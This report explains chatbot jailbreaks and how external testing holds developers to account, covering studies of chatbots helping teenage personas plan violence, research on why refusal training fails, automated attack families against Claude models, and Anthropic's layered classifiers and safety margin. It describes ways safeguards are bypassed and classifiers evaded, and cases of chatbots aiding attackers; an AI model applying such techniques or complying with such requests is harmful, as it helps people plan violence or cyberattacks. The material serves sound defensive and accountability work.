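# Jailbreaks of frontier chatbots and how they are used to hold AI developers to account

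## What a jailbreak is and what it is not

A jailbreak is a way of prompting an AI chatbot that bypasses its safeguards and gets it to give help its developer meant it to refuse. The term comes from mobile phones, where it means removing the manufacturer's restrictions. Some people jailbreak chatbots out of curiosity, some to help them commit crimes, and others to find out whether a product is as safe as its developer says. The last group's findings now reach newspapers, legislators and courts.

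### Models, chatbots and safeguards

A language model is a computer program that predicts text. Its developer trains it on an enormous body of writing, adjusting the program's internal numbers, called weights, until it can plausibly continue almost any passage. Further training turns it into an assistant that answers questions and carries out instructions. Frontier models are the most capable models at a given time. According to *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the evidence with contributions from over 100 experts, at least 700 million people use leading AI systems each week.

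A chatbot is a product built around such a model. The company that sells it adds an app or web page, user accounts, software that checks what goes in and what comes out, and a system prompt, a set of standing instructions the model receives before the user's first message. ChatGPT is OpenAI's chatbot, Claude is Anthropic's and Gemini is Google's.

The large providers also have usage policies, which typically prohibit customers from using the product to build weapons, break into computer systems or plan violence. A policy can't stop anyone by itself, but a company can enforce it by closing accounts. A mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, Canada, in February 2026 showed the limits of this. Security Management's *For Violent Attackers, AI Chatbots Prove Dangerously Helpful* reports that OpenAI had earlier banned the attacker from ChatGPT for breaking its policy, but she opened a second account and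 kept talking to the chatbot.

A safeguard is any measure a developer takes to stop its model from giving dangerous help, including banning accounts. Most of the argument about jailbreaks concerns two safeguards, refusal training and safety classifiers. Refusal training teaches the model to decline harmful requests. A safety classifier is a separate, smaller AI system that checks requests or answers and blocks the dangerous ones. Bengio and colleagues note that several companies released new models with additional safeguards in 2025, after testing could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons.

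None of this is fully reliable. *Science & Tech Spotlight* (2025), a publication on malicious use from the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits and investigates for Congress, attributes the problem to the fact that generative AI "cannot easily distinguish harmless requests from malicious instructions or use". A nurse and a poisoner might ask how a poison acts in exactly the same words.

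### What counts

Each part of the definition rules something out. The attacker works by prompting, through the text box every customer uses, so opening a second account in the Tumbler Ridge case was ban evasion, not a jailbreak. A jailbreak must also get past a safeguard, meaning that the same request would have been refused or blocked if made plainly. Finally, the developer must have meant to withhold the help, which excludes answers that a reader may find alarming but the company allows.

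GAO gives examples of how attackers can get past a safeguard. They may disguise the purpose of a request by asking the model to play a character without the usual limits, or by approaching a forbidden subject in small steps that each look harmless.

People use "jailbreak" both for getting a single shocking answer from a chatbot and for a reusable method that works on most harmful requests in a whole domain, though the first warrants less alarm. Davies discusses the second kind, the universal jailbreak, in *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk on the work of a UK AI Security Institute team that attacks frontier models to find their weaknesses. He sets aside one-off cases in which a model said something toxic, and compares a universal jailbreak to a recipe.

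Prompt injection differs from a jailbreak because the user is the victim rather than the person seeking a forbidden result. An attacker plants text in a web page, an email or a document, and when the user asks an AI assistant to read it, the model mistakes the planted text for an instruction. The assistant might then forward private messages to a stranger. The user usually has no idea that anything is wrong.

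Some developers publish the weights of their models. Anyone who downloads the weights can alter them until the model stops refusing, without any clever prompt, and a classifier that runs on the developer's servers doesn't protect copies running elsewhere. Davies saw real progress in the safeguards of some closed models but much less where attackers have direct access to the weights, so good results for a closed model are poor evidence about the safety of an open one.

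Extracting a system prompt means getting a chatbot to reveal the standing instructions its company gave it. These may be embarrassing or commercially useful, but they do not in themselves bring the reader any closer to a weapon. In practice, extraction overlaps with jailbreaking, because similar wording tricks can work for both and an attacker may learn from a leaked system prompt what the developer is worried about.

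GAO groups harmful answers, leaked information and modified systems together as malicious use. This grouping may be adequate for a general warning to policymakers, but it is too coarse for holding a developer to account, because the remedies have little in common. For example, a company can retrain a chatbot after a jailbreak, but nobody can recall model weights that thousands of people have already downloaded.

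### When nobody disguises the request

A chatbot can also give harmful help to someone who has not tried to trick it. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a non-profit that campaigns against online harms, tested for this with CNN and published the results in March 2026 as *Killer Apps*. Engadget's *Most AI chatbots will help users plan violent attacks, study finds* reports that the researchers posed as 13-year-old boys in November and December 2025 and tried ten chatbots: ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude, Microsoft Copilot, Meta AI, DeepSeek, Perplexity, Snapchat's My AI, Character.AI and Replika.

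The researchers used one account in the United States and one in Ireland to test 18 scenarios, including school attacks, assassinations of politicians and bombings of synagogues, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Chatbots Fail Safety Tests*. In each scenario, two messages revealed that the user had violence in mind, and two more asked for practical help, such as where to find a target or a weapon, according to Gizmodo's *AI Chatbots Are Mostly Helpful When Planning Public Acts of Violence*. The researchers ran every scenario twice, which produced 72 answers to requests for help per chatbot and 720 in all.

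Eight of the ten chatbots helped in more than half of their answers. Perplexity helped in 100% of cases and Meta AI in 97%, while Claude refused in 68% and My AI in 54%. *Eight in 10 popular AI chatbots would help teenagers plan violent attacks* (Desmarais, 2026) also gives these percentages. Claude was the only chatbot that consistently tried to talk the user out of violence. It did so in 76% of its answers, more than the 68% in which it refused, so some answers must have discouraged the user without refusing the request. Character.AI, whose chatbots play fictional characters, went furthest in the opposite direction and encouraged violence in seven cases.

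Gizmodo thought the findings limited in scope and statistical rigour, which is a fair criticism of the middle of the ranking. My AI's 54% amounts to 39 refusals out of 72. Had three of those answers gone the other way, it would no longer have refused more than half the time, and the headline would have been that nine in ten chatbots mostly helped, not eight. The gap between Perplexity and Claude is far too wide for a few changed answers to close. ChatGPT was among the eight that mostly helped, yet Gizmodo describes My AI as a mere wrapper around ChatGPT. If so, part of the difference between the two may come from safeguards Snapchat built into its product rather than from the model itself.

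The testers did not jailbreak the chatbots. As Security Management explains, they put clues to the user's intentions in the prompts so that the chatbots would detect them. The lie about their age should, if anything, have made the chatbots more cautious. Each conversation built up over several messages, somewhat like the small-steps attack that GAO describes, but the opening messages revealed where it was going, which an attacker of that kind would hide.

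An earlier study by the Center, *Fake Friend* (2025), does contain very simple jailbreaks. Researchers again posed as 13-year-olds and asked ChatGPT about topics such as self-harm and getting drunk. When ChatGPT declined some of the questions, the researchers got around the refusals by giving a false reason for asking. Better Internet for Kids' *Meeting with the Centre for Countering Digital Hate* (2026), the minutes of a briefing for people who work on online child safety in Europe, also records that 43% of responses overall contained harmful content, and 53% when the Center put the same questions to ChatGPT after the launch of GPT-5. These percentages don't show how many of the harmful answers came only after a refusal.

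The distinction affects what one can reasonably ask of a developer. A company whose chatbot gives in to a jailbreak can reply that it had a safeguard and that someone worked to get around it. The argument is then about how much work that took. The company can't give this reply if its chatbot helps a would-be attacker who has made his intent clear, because either it had no safeguard for that case or the safeguard failed in the most obvious case it was meant to handle. Compliance without a jailbreak also makes dangerous help available to people who act on impulse and would never look for a jailbreak.

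Desmarais quotes Imran Ahmed, the Center's chief executive, who took Claude's refusals as proof that guardrails exist and that the "will to implement them is absent". One company's refusals do show that refusing is feasible, but the study cannot establish that the will is absent. Claude itself did not refuse in 23 of its 72 answers. The test also consisted entirely of violent conversations, so it cannot show how many innocent questions about school maps or hunting rifles a stricter chatbot would turn away, a drawback that a developer might have weighed in good faith. Meta and Microsoft replied that they had made fixes, Google and OpenAI pointed to newer models, and Character.AI pointed to the disclaimers on its service.

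### When the request is ordinary

Programmers often ask chatbots to repair code, and repairing a security hole involves finding it. Anyone who compares the repaired version with the original can see where the hole was, which is useful to an intruder if other people's machines still run the old version. Has a person who asked for the repair, and got it, jailbroken the model? The question had practical consequences in June 2026, when a dispute over code repair was part of the withdrawal of Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5.

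The user's intent cannot determine whether a prompt is a jailbreak. An honest maintainer and an intruder may send the same code with the same sentence, and the model has no other information to tell them apart. Researchers who test safeguards do not intend to use what they obtain, so a definition that required bad intent would exclude every jailbreak they produce.

A better test is whether the request got past a limit the developer had set. Suppose a developer allows its model to find and fix flaws, and tries to block only the writing of working attacks. Repairing a program is then permitted, so a request for a repair is not a jailbreak, even if the answer would be useful to an attacker. One can still object that the limit is in the wrong place, but that is a complaint about the policy. Now suppose the developer's safeguards block requests to locate exploitable flaws, and a request for a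 repair reveals the same flaws. The innocent wording disguises a blocked request, so the result is a jailbreak even though every word of the request is ordinary.

If a jailbreak depends on limits the developer sets, a developer that forbids very little will have very few jailbreaks. Perplexity helped in every answer it gave in the Center's test, so there were no refusals to bypass. Counting jailbreaks is therefore a poor way to compare companies unless one also considers what each sets out to refuse.

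### External scrutiny

External scrutiny means that people who do not work for a company examine its product, such as academics, campaigners, journalists, government testers or auditors. Some of them have the company's cooperation. Davies, for example, describes working with OpenAI and Anthropic to find, report and help fix attacks. The Center and CNN published their results.

People who test chatbots can also take their findings to those with more power. Ahmed cited the result about the ten chatbots when he testified before the New York City Council in October 2026, according to *Media Monitor* (2026). In Europe, the Center has argued that the EU's Digital Services Act, which regulates online platforms and search engines, should apply to all chatbots, according to Better Internet for Kids. Public bodies sometimes run tests themselves. GAO investigators tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and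 Grok in May 2026 and obtained detailed plans for attacks in less than half a day, according to Raw Story's *Chatbots tricked into plotting mass-casualty bombings as guardrails fail* (2026). GAO can report to Congress and make recommendations, but it cannot fine a company or order a product off the market, as regulators and courts can.

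## Why refusal training can be bypassed

Users began sharing jailbreaks on social media soon after OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022. Developers retrained their models against the ones they saw, but new ones kept working. *Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) traced this to two weaknesses in how developers train models to refuse, and later accounts often start from its explanation.

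### Competing aims and uneven coverage

Training teaches a chatbot to continue text plausibly, follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. These aims usually don't conflict, but an attacker can write a prompt in which following a harmless-looking instruction, or continuing the text in the most natural way, makes a refusal unlikely. Wei and colleagues called this weakness competing objectives and argued that a larger model would not fix it, because the conflict lies in what the training rewards. For example, the method used to train InstructGPT, a forerunner of GPT-4, taught the model to be safe but also penalised it for moving too far from its original text predictions.

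The other weakness, mismatched generalization, arises because refusal training covers far fewer kinds of text than the data from which a model learns language. The model can therefore understand requests in forms it was never trained to refuse. Greater capability can make this worse. GPT-3.5 Turbo mostly failed to understand requests written in a common text encoding, so it gave no useful answer. GPT-4 understood them and complied with about a third of the harmful ones.

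To test the theory, Wei and colleagues tried 30 jailbreak methods on these two models and on Anthropic's Claude v1.3. They used 32 harmful requests taken or adapted from the developers' own red-teaming, the practice of deliberately attacking a system to find its weaknesses before others do. Without a jailbreak, GPT-4 complied with one request and Claude with none, but at least one method worked for each request on each model. One attack included wording meant to set the model's objectives against each other. When the researchers reversed that wording, the attack's success rate on GPT-4 fell from 25% to zero.

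Claude v1.3 refused every role-play attack, and there is evidence that Anthropic had trained it against them. But it also refused a harmless request written in the same role-play style, and it remained vulnerable to the other jailbreak methods.

The experiment counted any on-topic answer, accurate or not, and the researchers could not inspect the models' training. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) accordingly treats their account as a prominent hypothesis. Evidence from other languages only partly supports it. *Do Methods to Jailbreak and Defend LLMs Generalize Across Languages?* (2025) compared ten languages and found that models tended to give more unsafe answers in languages where they were less accurate. English was the safest language for the open models, as expected if most refusal training is in English, but it was among the least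 safe for Anthropic's Sonnet.

### A simple feature inside the model

A language model represents text internally as long lists of numbers. Researchers can look for a "direction" in these numbers, a consistent pattern of change that goes with a particular concept or behaviour. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) examined 13 open chat models and found a single direction for refusal in each. Erasing it largely stopped the models from refusing harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones. For example, one model declined to list the health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous.

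Arditi and colleagues also found that one kind of automatically generated jailbreak suppressed the same signal they had erased. A prompt can therefore have an effect similar to erasing the signal, even though typing into Claude or ChatGPT can't erase anything inside the model.

The effect was less uniform than their title suggests. The altered version of the largest Qwen model complied with 78% of 159 harmful requests. The altered version of the largest Llama-2 model complied with only 4.4% when it had its standard system prompt, but 62.9% when it didn't. Wollschläger and colleagues later found families of directions that can control refusal, and Zhao and colleagues found that a model represents the harmfulness of a request separately from the decision to refuse it. *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety in many languages, reviews both results. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models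 than a Single Direction* (2026) distinguishes 11 kinds of refusal, each with its own direction, though pushing a model along any of them leads to much the same trade-off between refusing harmful requests and refusing harmless ones.

The finding that models represent harm separately from refusal is the more useful one for defenders, because a jailbreak may suppress the refusal while the model still represents the request as harmful. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) shows that this internal signal remains readable deep into an answer and grows clearer as the answer continues, so a safeguard could in principle read it and stop the model partway through.

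### The first words of an answer

Refusals tend to begin with stock phrases. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) found that the chat version of Llama-2 began 96.1% of its answers to harmful requests with one of two such phrases. The base version had received no refusal training, but when the researchers made its answers begin with a stock apology, its rate of harmful answers fell from 68.6% to 2.1%. Much of the apparent safety came from the opening words, because text that begins as a refusal usually continues as one.

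Qi and colleagues compared models with and without refusal training word by word and found that their predictions differed mainly at the very start of an answer. When the answer already began with harmful text, the trained models' rate of harmful answers rose from near zero to over 50%. They called this shallow safety alignment. It helps explain why quite different attacks succeed once they get past the opening of an answer.

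Refusal training does little to change a model's behaviour beyond the first words of an answer, partly because people who write example answers don't naturally write one that starts to help and then refuses. When developers instead reward or penalise the model's own answers, a model that has learned to open with a refusal hardly ever produces a harmful opening, so it has little chance to learn to recover from one. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (Lyu, Cai and colleagues, 2026) adds a mathematical explanation. Even before refusal training, a model confidently predicts the rest of a refusal once the first words point towards one, so the later words produce almost no correction during training.

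Qi and colleagues tried to fix this by training models on examples that begin harmfully and then turn back to a refusal, which often made the models more resistant to common attacks. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports that changing the order of training suppressed unsafe answers about three times as strongly, including well past the opening of an answer. Lyu and colleagues doubt that extending safety training deeper into an answer is enough, because in their experiments a short harmful passage could redirect a model even after a long refusal. They propose training models to recover at any point in an answer.

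It is hard to tell how far these repairs have reached commercial chatbots. *ShallowDefend* (2026) still describes refusal training in current models as shallow, and proposes a model that assesses the request before committing to an answer. But *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey, cautions that the evidence comes from selected models and settings. The word-by-word measurements above come from open models such as Llama and Gemma, so they don't establish that the latest closed models have the same fault.

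### Kinds of attack

Most known attacks use one or more of four approaches. False framing presents a harmful request as part of a legitimate activity, which puts helpfulness in conflict with safety. Disguised wording rewords the request in a way that the model can read but that its refusal training did not cover. Gradual steering, the small-steps approach that GAO describes, exploits the model's tendency to stay consistent with the conversation so far. Automated search uses a program, often another language model, to generate and test new versions of a request until one works, so it can find weaknesses that nobody had identified.

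*SoK*, a survey of jailbreak research (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2026), divides attacks more finely into seven classes. Most of the attacks it lists require only the ability to send prompts and read the answers. The survey also found far fewer studies of defences than of attacks, partly because attacking is easier, since an attacker needs only one way in while a defender has to close them all.

### What has been repaired: a test of three Claude models

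*Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026) provides the best recent evidence on which of these weaknesses remain. Franco heads the AI Security Lab at the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence in Turin. The study appeared in June 2026 with results for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, and a later revision added Fable 5.1.

Franco assembled 7,826 "harmful intents", short statements of something a model should not help with, in ten categories from privacy to child safety. An open model with its refusals removed then served as the attacker, using four families of attack. Tree search develops several versions of a prompt at once and drops the weak ones. Iterative refinement rewrites a prompt after each refusal. Persuasion reframes the request once, without feedback. Fixed disguises apply ready-made encodings and templates, including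 some familiar role-play scripts.

Franco counted an apparent success only if at least four of five judge models, each from a different company, rated the answer harmful. The percentages are shares of attempts.

| Attack family | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree search | 8.52% | 5.02% | 8.75% |
| Iterative refinement (partial coverage) | 7.66% | 4.70% | not run |
| Persuasion | 3.00% | 0.42% | 7.63% |
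| Fixed disguises | 0.17% | 0.04% | not run |
| Tree search and persuasion combined | 5.76% | 2.72% | 8.19% |

Fixed disguises have almost stopped working. In 46,956 attempts on each model, they produced 80 confirmed successes against Opus 4.8 and 17 against Fable 5. In 2023, a single encoding worked on about a third of the requests Wei and colleagues tested. The two studies used different requests and judged answers differently, but those differences can hardly explain such a large gap. Coverage has evidently improved, at least for the disguises developers know about.

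Adaptive attacks still work, and they tend to succeed early. Against Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, more than half of the successes that the tree search itself recorded came at the first step. None of the four families was designed to test gradual steering within one long conversation, so the study does not show how far developers have fixed that weakness.

Fable 5.1, the newest of the three models, did worst overall and was especially weak against persuasion. Fable 5 was clearly more robust than Opus 4.8. The models also failed on different subjects. Opus 4.8 gave way on 26.7% of attempts concerning phishing and ransomware, where both Fable models were at or near zero. Fable 5.1 gave way on 45.6% of attempts concerning psychological manipulation, and Fable 5 was the worst of the three on misinformation. Under tree search, however, Fable 5.1 had roughly half as many failures on child safety as Fable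 5. Buyers therefore can't assume that an update will be as safe as the previous version, since it may be safer on some subjects and less safe on others.

Part of Fable 5's lead comes from attempts where it returned no answer. In the two attack families that all three models faced, it answered only 56.1% of attempts, against 91.0% for Opus 4.8 and 76.4% for Fable 5.1. Among answered attempts, tree search succeeded at similar rates (10.1% for Opus 4.8, 9.7% for Fable 5 and 12.1% for Fable 5.1), but the gap in persuasion remained, at 3.1%, 0.7% and 9.5% respectively. For protecting the public, returning no answer works as well as a refusal, but it may also mean that the model turns away more honest users, which this test did not measure.

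A more serious problem with the comparison between Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 is that the attacker was a newer model in the later round, so some of the difference may be due to a better attacker. Franco replies that a stronger attacker should have raised success rates about equally across families, and that it could not explain the improvement on child safety. But I think persuasion results may depend more on how well the attacker writes than tree search results do, because persuasion gives the attacker a single try.

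 Franco accepts that only the direction of the change is defensible, not its size, and has not rerun Fable 5 with the newer attacker.

The judges also differed widely, with Gemini 3.8 Flash flagging 20.0% of the answers sent to the panel as harmful and GPT-6 Astra Pro flagging 66.5%. Fable 5 ranked as the most robust model however many votes Franco required, but Opus 4.8 was the least robust if one or two votes were enough. People have checked only small samples of the verdicts. The study also left out a finished product's filters and monitoring, which would lower the rates.

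Franco concludes that even the best models remain "reliably breakable under sustained automated pressure". That is fair if it means that a persistent attacker will get some harmful answers, since small success rates add up over many attempts. But for most intents, every attack in the table failed, so it would be wrong to infer that an attacker can reliably get the particular answer he wants.

### Is perfect resistance impossible?

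Many researchers go further and argue that no amount of repair will ever be enough. Their argument can be set out as follows:

- Premise 1: Training makes harmful answers rarer but does not remove them from what the model can produce.
- Premise 2: If a model can produce a harmful answer, some prompt will draw it out.
- Premise 3: No filter around the model can stop every harmful answer and still let every harmless one through.
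- Conclusion: Any useful chatbot can be jailbroken.

The word "useful" is essential, since a chatbot that refuses everything is perfectly resistant.

Premise 1 describes today's methods. Dutt, Mao and Chattopadhyay (2026) point out in *On the Limits of Support-Preserving Alignment and Bounded Filtering* that common training techniques make harmful answers less probable without removing the underlying ability. In their experiments, more filtering reduced harmful answers, but the rate always levelled off above zero. But they detected harm largely by keywords, so the remaining answers may include harmless ones that contained those keywords. The premise would be false for a model that had never acquired the dangerous knowledge or had lost it.

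For Premise 2 there is a mathematical proof, by Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*. They treat a model as a mixture of a well-behaved part and an ill-behaved part. Let α be the weight of the ill-behaved part, β a measure of how strongly each sentence of a prompt can distinguish the two, and ε the permitted distance from fully bad behaviour. Then a prompt exists that produces the bad behaviour, with a length in sentences of

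(ln(1/α) + ln(1/ε) + ln 4) / β.

The length of the prompt needed depends on α only through its logarithm, so making bad behaviour much rarer lengthens the prompt very little. Wolf and colleagues estimated β at between 5 and 20 for Llama models. With those values, cutting α a thousandfold adds between about a third of a sentence and one and a half sentences.

The proof is valid for models that fit its assumptions, but it is uncertain how well real models fit them. It assumes that the ill-behaved part of the model stays bad whatever the prompt, and nobody can extract such a part from a real model. Wolf and colleagues used a specially trained model as a stand-in and studied traits such as agreeableness, not accurate instructions for a weapon. *Mission Impossible* (2024) contains another theorem that jailbreaks are unavoidable, but it assumes that an attacker can already find prompts that move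 the model's answers towards harm, which is a large part of what a sceptic would dispute.

Premise 3 has attracted the most theoretical work. In *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) prove that for some models no efficient filter can tell harmful prompts from innocent ones. Their proof uses a cryptographic puzzle that takes a set amount of computation to open, which the model has time to do but a much faster filter does not. The result depends on standard cryptographic assumptions. They concede that the model they construct may behave in a contrived way, but argue that contrived weaknesses have become real before, as when a thief took over $60 million from Ethereum contracts in 2016. This is a good reason for caution, but it does not show that any existing chatbot resembles their construction.

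In *The Defense Trilemma*, Bhatt, Munshi and colleagues (2026) prove a similar result for defences that rewrite a prompt before it reaches the model. If such a defence changes similar prompts in similar ways and leaves safe ones usable, it must let some unsafe outputs through. They wrote the proof with prompt injection in mind, and say it does not rule out better training, a different model design or a defence that gives up some usefulness.

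*No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (Amer, Kinczel and Long, 2026) gives the most general result. It calls a filter exact if it blocks every forbidden output and passes every permitted one. For a model that can produce any finite text, an exact filter exists only if the rule is decidable, meaning that some procedure can always determine correctly whether an output is forbidden. If the rule is undecidable, every filter makes infinitely many mistakes. A ban on a list of phrases is decidable, but a ban on programs that would ever do something harmful when run is not, for the same reason that no program can tell in every case whether another program will eventually stop.

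Real chatbots, however, produce outputs of limited length. Amer and colleagues note that an exact filter for such outputs always exists in principle, although there may be no practical way to find it. Even a filter that is wrong about infinitely many texts could rarely make mistakes in practice, because those texts could be ones that no user will ever see.

The three premises therefore do not prove that every useful chatbot can be jailbroken. The theorems concern idealised models or particular kinds of defence, and Premise 1 might not hold if the methods change. For the chatbots people use, the evidence is that researchers keep finding jailbreaks in models that developers have worked hard to protect. This is strong evidence that the next model can be jailbroken too, but weaker evidence about models built in a different way.

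A demand that a chatbot never give harmful help is therefore a poor standard for holding its developer to account. Amer and colleagues recommend that rules state a tolerated error rate for a given use and a given kind of attacker. They also reject the excuse that a developer bears no responsibility for failures because perfection is impossible.

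## Layered safeguards and their cost to honest users

A developer that can't make any one safeguard perfect can use several at once, so that a jailbreak which gets past one may fail against the next. Engineers call this defence in depth. But safeguards also block some harmless requests, so honest users are sometimes refused.

### One request and the layers it meets

Suppose someone pastes the source code of a hospital's booking system into Claude Fable 5 and asks for a program to break into it. Anthropic has described Fable 5's safeguards in unusual detail, but nearly all of that information comes from the company itself.

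The model itself should refuse requests of this kind, because it has been trained to. That training also covers subjects for which the developer has built no classifier. But the model is also trained to be helpful, so a user can try to argue it out of refusing.

A safety classifier screens a chatbot's text and does not have to be helpful itself. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes Anthropic's first design, which used two classifiers. One read the user's prompt. The other read the answer as the model wrote it and could cut it off partway, which catches a dangerous answer to an innocent-looking question. A language model turns a "constitution", a set of plain-language rules about what is allowed and forbidden, into many training examples for the classifiers, so the developer can respond to a new danger by changing the rules and retraining.

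Some answers look harmless without the question. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that attackers exploited this weakness in the first design, so Anthropic built an "exchange classifier" that judges the question and answer together. Evading the older design did have a drawback for attackers, because two of the disguises that worked against it lowered Claude Opus 4's score on a test of difficult science questions from 74.2% to 49% with one and 32.3% with the other.

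Another layer is a probe, a simple formula that reads the model's internal numbers as it works and estimates whether the conversation is harmful. It adds almost no computation, since the model has to produce those numbers anyway. It may also catch things that an outside classifier misses, because a model has to interpret a disguised request before it can answer it well. Cunningham and colleagues found that the mistakes of a probe and an outside classifier were less correlated than those of two outside classifiers, and that combining a probe with an outside classifier worked better than using either alone.

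Fable 5 uses both. According to the model's *System Card* (Anthropic, 2026), a probe screens all traffic for cyber misuse and sends anything suspicious to a separate classifier. Whether a request is blocked depends on both results. When one is blocked, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead on most interfaces. The person asking about the hospital would get whatever help Opus 4.8 provides and a notice that the model had changed.

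An attacker might instead divide the job into many small, harmless-looking questions. Catching this requires reviewing the whole series, so Anthropic keeps all Fable 5 traffic for 30 days, including traffic from business customers. Later review can find much that live safeguards missed. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. In one, a group that Anthropic links to Russian espionage targeted more than 20 organisations and had Claude rebuild its malware whenever security products detected it.

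Apart from one attempt to copy a model's abilities, all the cases in that report involved older or smaller Claude models, not Fable 5 or its restricted counterpart, Mythos 5. Anthropic credits Fable 5's safeguards for the absence of cyber cases. But Fable 5 was generally available for only about two of the months the report covers, and investigations take time, so the absence is weak evidence that the safeguards work.

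Reviewers can notice a pattern of activity without knowing what it means. McPhillips (2026) reported for CNN, in *Anthropic says it blocked possible attempts to use AI to develop bioweapons*, that Anthropic reviewed 30 days of activity for biological misuse and found about 35 research efforts that it considered worrying. The people in its published case studies were working scientists, and the company could not tell whether they intended harm.

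When the evidence is clearer, the developer can close the account. Anthropic has published an analysis of 832 of the accounts it banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Bans matter because attackers can try again. If a classifier stopped 99% of attempts and each attempt were independent, someone who made 100 attempts would have a 63% chance of getting at least one through. A ban can end these attempts early if the attacker can't return. In one case in Anthropic's misuse report, an attacker kept working for about three weeks with a stolen access key.

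All these layers would give the wrong result if the person asking about the booking system were a security tester the hospital had hired. Restricted access deals with this by establishing who is asking. Mythos 5 is the same model as Fable 5 with some safeguards lifted, and Anthropic first offered it to vetted organisations that defend important software. Anthropic directs other security professionals to Opus 4.8 through a verification programme. This helps honest experts who can prove who they are, but not a student or a volunteer maintainer of free software who has no employer to vouch for them.

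To measure how much each layer adds, Sharma and colleagues took a sample of prompts that testers had written to defeat the first classifiers and ran them against versions of Claude with different protections. The prompts succeeded about 16% of the time against a model with no safety training and 14% against one with refusal training. Adding the input classifier cut this to 2%, and adding the output classifier as well cut it to 0.5%. The figure for the unprotected model is low because many testers had reworded the questions so much that the answers were no longer harmful. We therefore can't infer much from these results about how refusal training handles blunt requests, but the classifiers clearly provided most of the protection against people who were trying to get around them.

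A fault in the surrounding software can also make a good classifier ineffective. In the same study, a programming error let the system keep sending text for a short while after the classifier had flagged it, so one tester seemed to have found a jailbreak that worked on every question.

### The safety margin

A classifier scores each conversation, and the system blocks those that score above a threshold set by the developer. Lowering the threshold blocks more attacks but also more honest requests.

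Anthropic deliberately set Fable 5's classifier to block many requests that the company thought were probably harmless, a band it calls the safety margin. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that a request has to look clearly safe to get through, and that the margin was much larger than for any earlier model. The margin is also meant to limit the damage from a jailbreak. If a trick gets a request just past the classifier, the request probably comes from the margin, so the attacker gains nothing very dangerous. More serious jailbreaks, especially universal ones, would also let through requests from beyond the margin.

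To decide what belongs where, Anthropic divides cyber requests into four categories.

| Category | Examples | What Fable 5's classifiers are meant to do |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware, other malware, sabotage of power or water supplies, taking stolen data out of a network | Block everything |
| High-risk dual use | Writing working attacks, testing a network by breaking into it, finding flaws that other widely available models can't find | Block, until Anthropic has better ways to limit access to trusted people |
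| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other models or tools can already find | Allow many requests, but block a large fraction as part of the safety margin |
| Benign use | Debugging, repairing simple or known flaws, installing updates, analysing logs | Allow, though some requests will be blocked by mistake |

The request for a program that breaks into the hospital's system belongs in the second category, whether it comes from a criminal or from the hospital's own tester. Some boundaries are very fine. For example, taking malware apart to see how it works is benign, but debugging it is prohibited.

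The boundary between high-risk and low-risk flaw-finding is even harder to draw, because it depends on what other companies' models can do, which a classifier can't determine from the request. The boundary also moves whenever a competitor releases a better model, so the same answer could be high-risk in June and low-risk in September. Defining the boundary this way is sensible, because blocking Fable 5 from finding a flaw that every other model can find would hinder defenders without slowing attackers much. But it also makes it difficult for outsiders to check a company's statement that a particular jailbreak reached only the margin. Anthropic took that view of all the Fable 5 jailbreaks reported by the end of June 2026.

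The margin also protects against some jailbreaks better than others. Anthropic's diagrams arrange requests by how dangerous they are, but a classifier can only sort them by how dangerous they look. The margin will probably still catch a harmful request that someone has made to look slightly safer, but it won't catch one that looks like ordinary debugging, however wide it is.

### Why a small error rate blocks so many people

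Very few chatbot users are planning an attack, so even an accurate classifier is wrong most of the times it blocks something.

Suppose ten out of one million requests are harmful, and a classifier catches 99% of them and wrongly flags 1% of the rest.

- Harmful requests caught: 99% of 10, or about 10.
- Honest requests blocked: 1% of 999,990, or about 10,000.

The system therefore blocks about a thousand honest requests for every harmful one. Catching the last 1% of harmful requests would hardly change this ratio. Wrongly flagging 0.05% of honest requests instead of 1% would reduce the number blocked from 10,000 to 500.

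Whether 10,000 false refusals are worth it depends on what the ten harmful requests could lead to. If one of them might help someone make a biological weapon, the false refusals seem justified. If the worst outcome is a vandalised website, 10,000 seems far too many. It would also be unfair to ban people because a classifier had flagged them once, since in this example only about one flagged request in a thousand would be harmful.

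### What the classifiers have cost in practice

Anthropic's first classifiers resisted jailbreaks but refused too many requests from honest users to be usable as a product. The company invited 405 people to attack a prototype and offered up to $15,000 for a successful jailbreak. Sharma and colleagues estimate that the testers spent more than 3,000 hours on it. The testers submitted 113 reports, but none described a jailbreak that got answers to all ten test questions with even half the detail an unprotected model would give. The prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude's website.

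A revised version, trained to block information about chemical weapons, was much more practical. It cut the success rate of a set of automated jailbreak attempts from 86% to under 5%. It refused an extra 0.38% of real conversations and added 23.7% to the cost of running the model. Applying the same method to the prototype's wider rules, which also covered biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, gave a false refusal rate of about 1.74%. How often a classifier refuses honest users depends heavily on how many subjects it has to cover.

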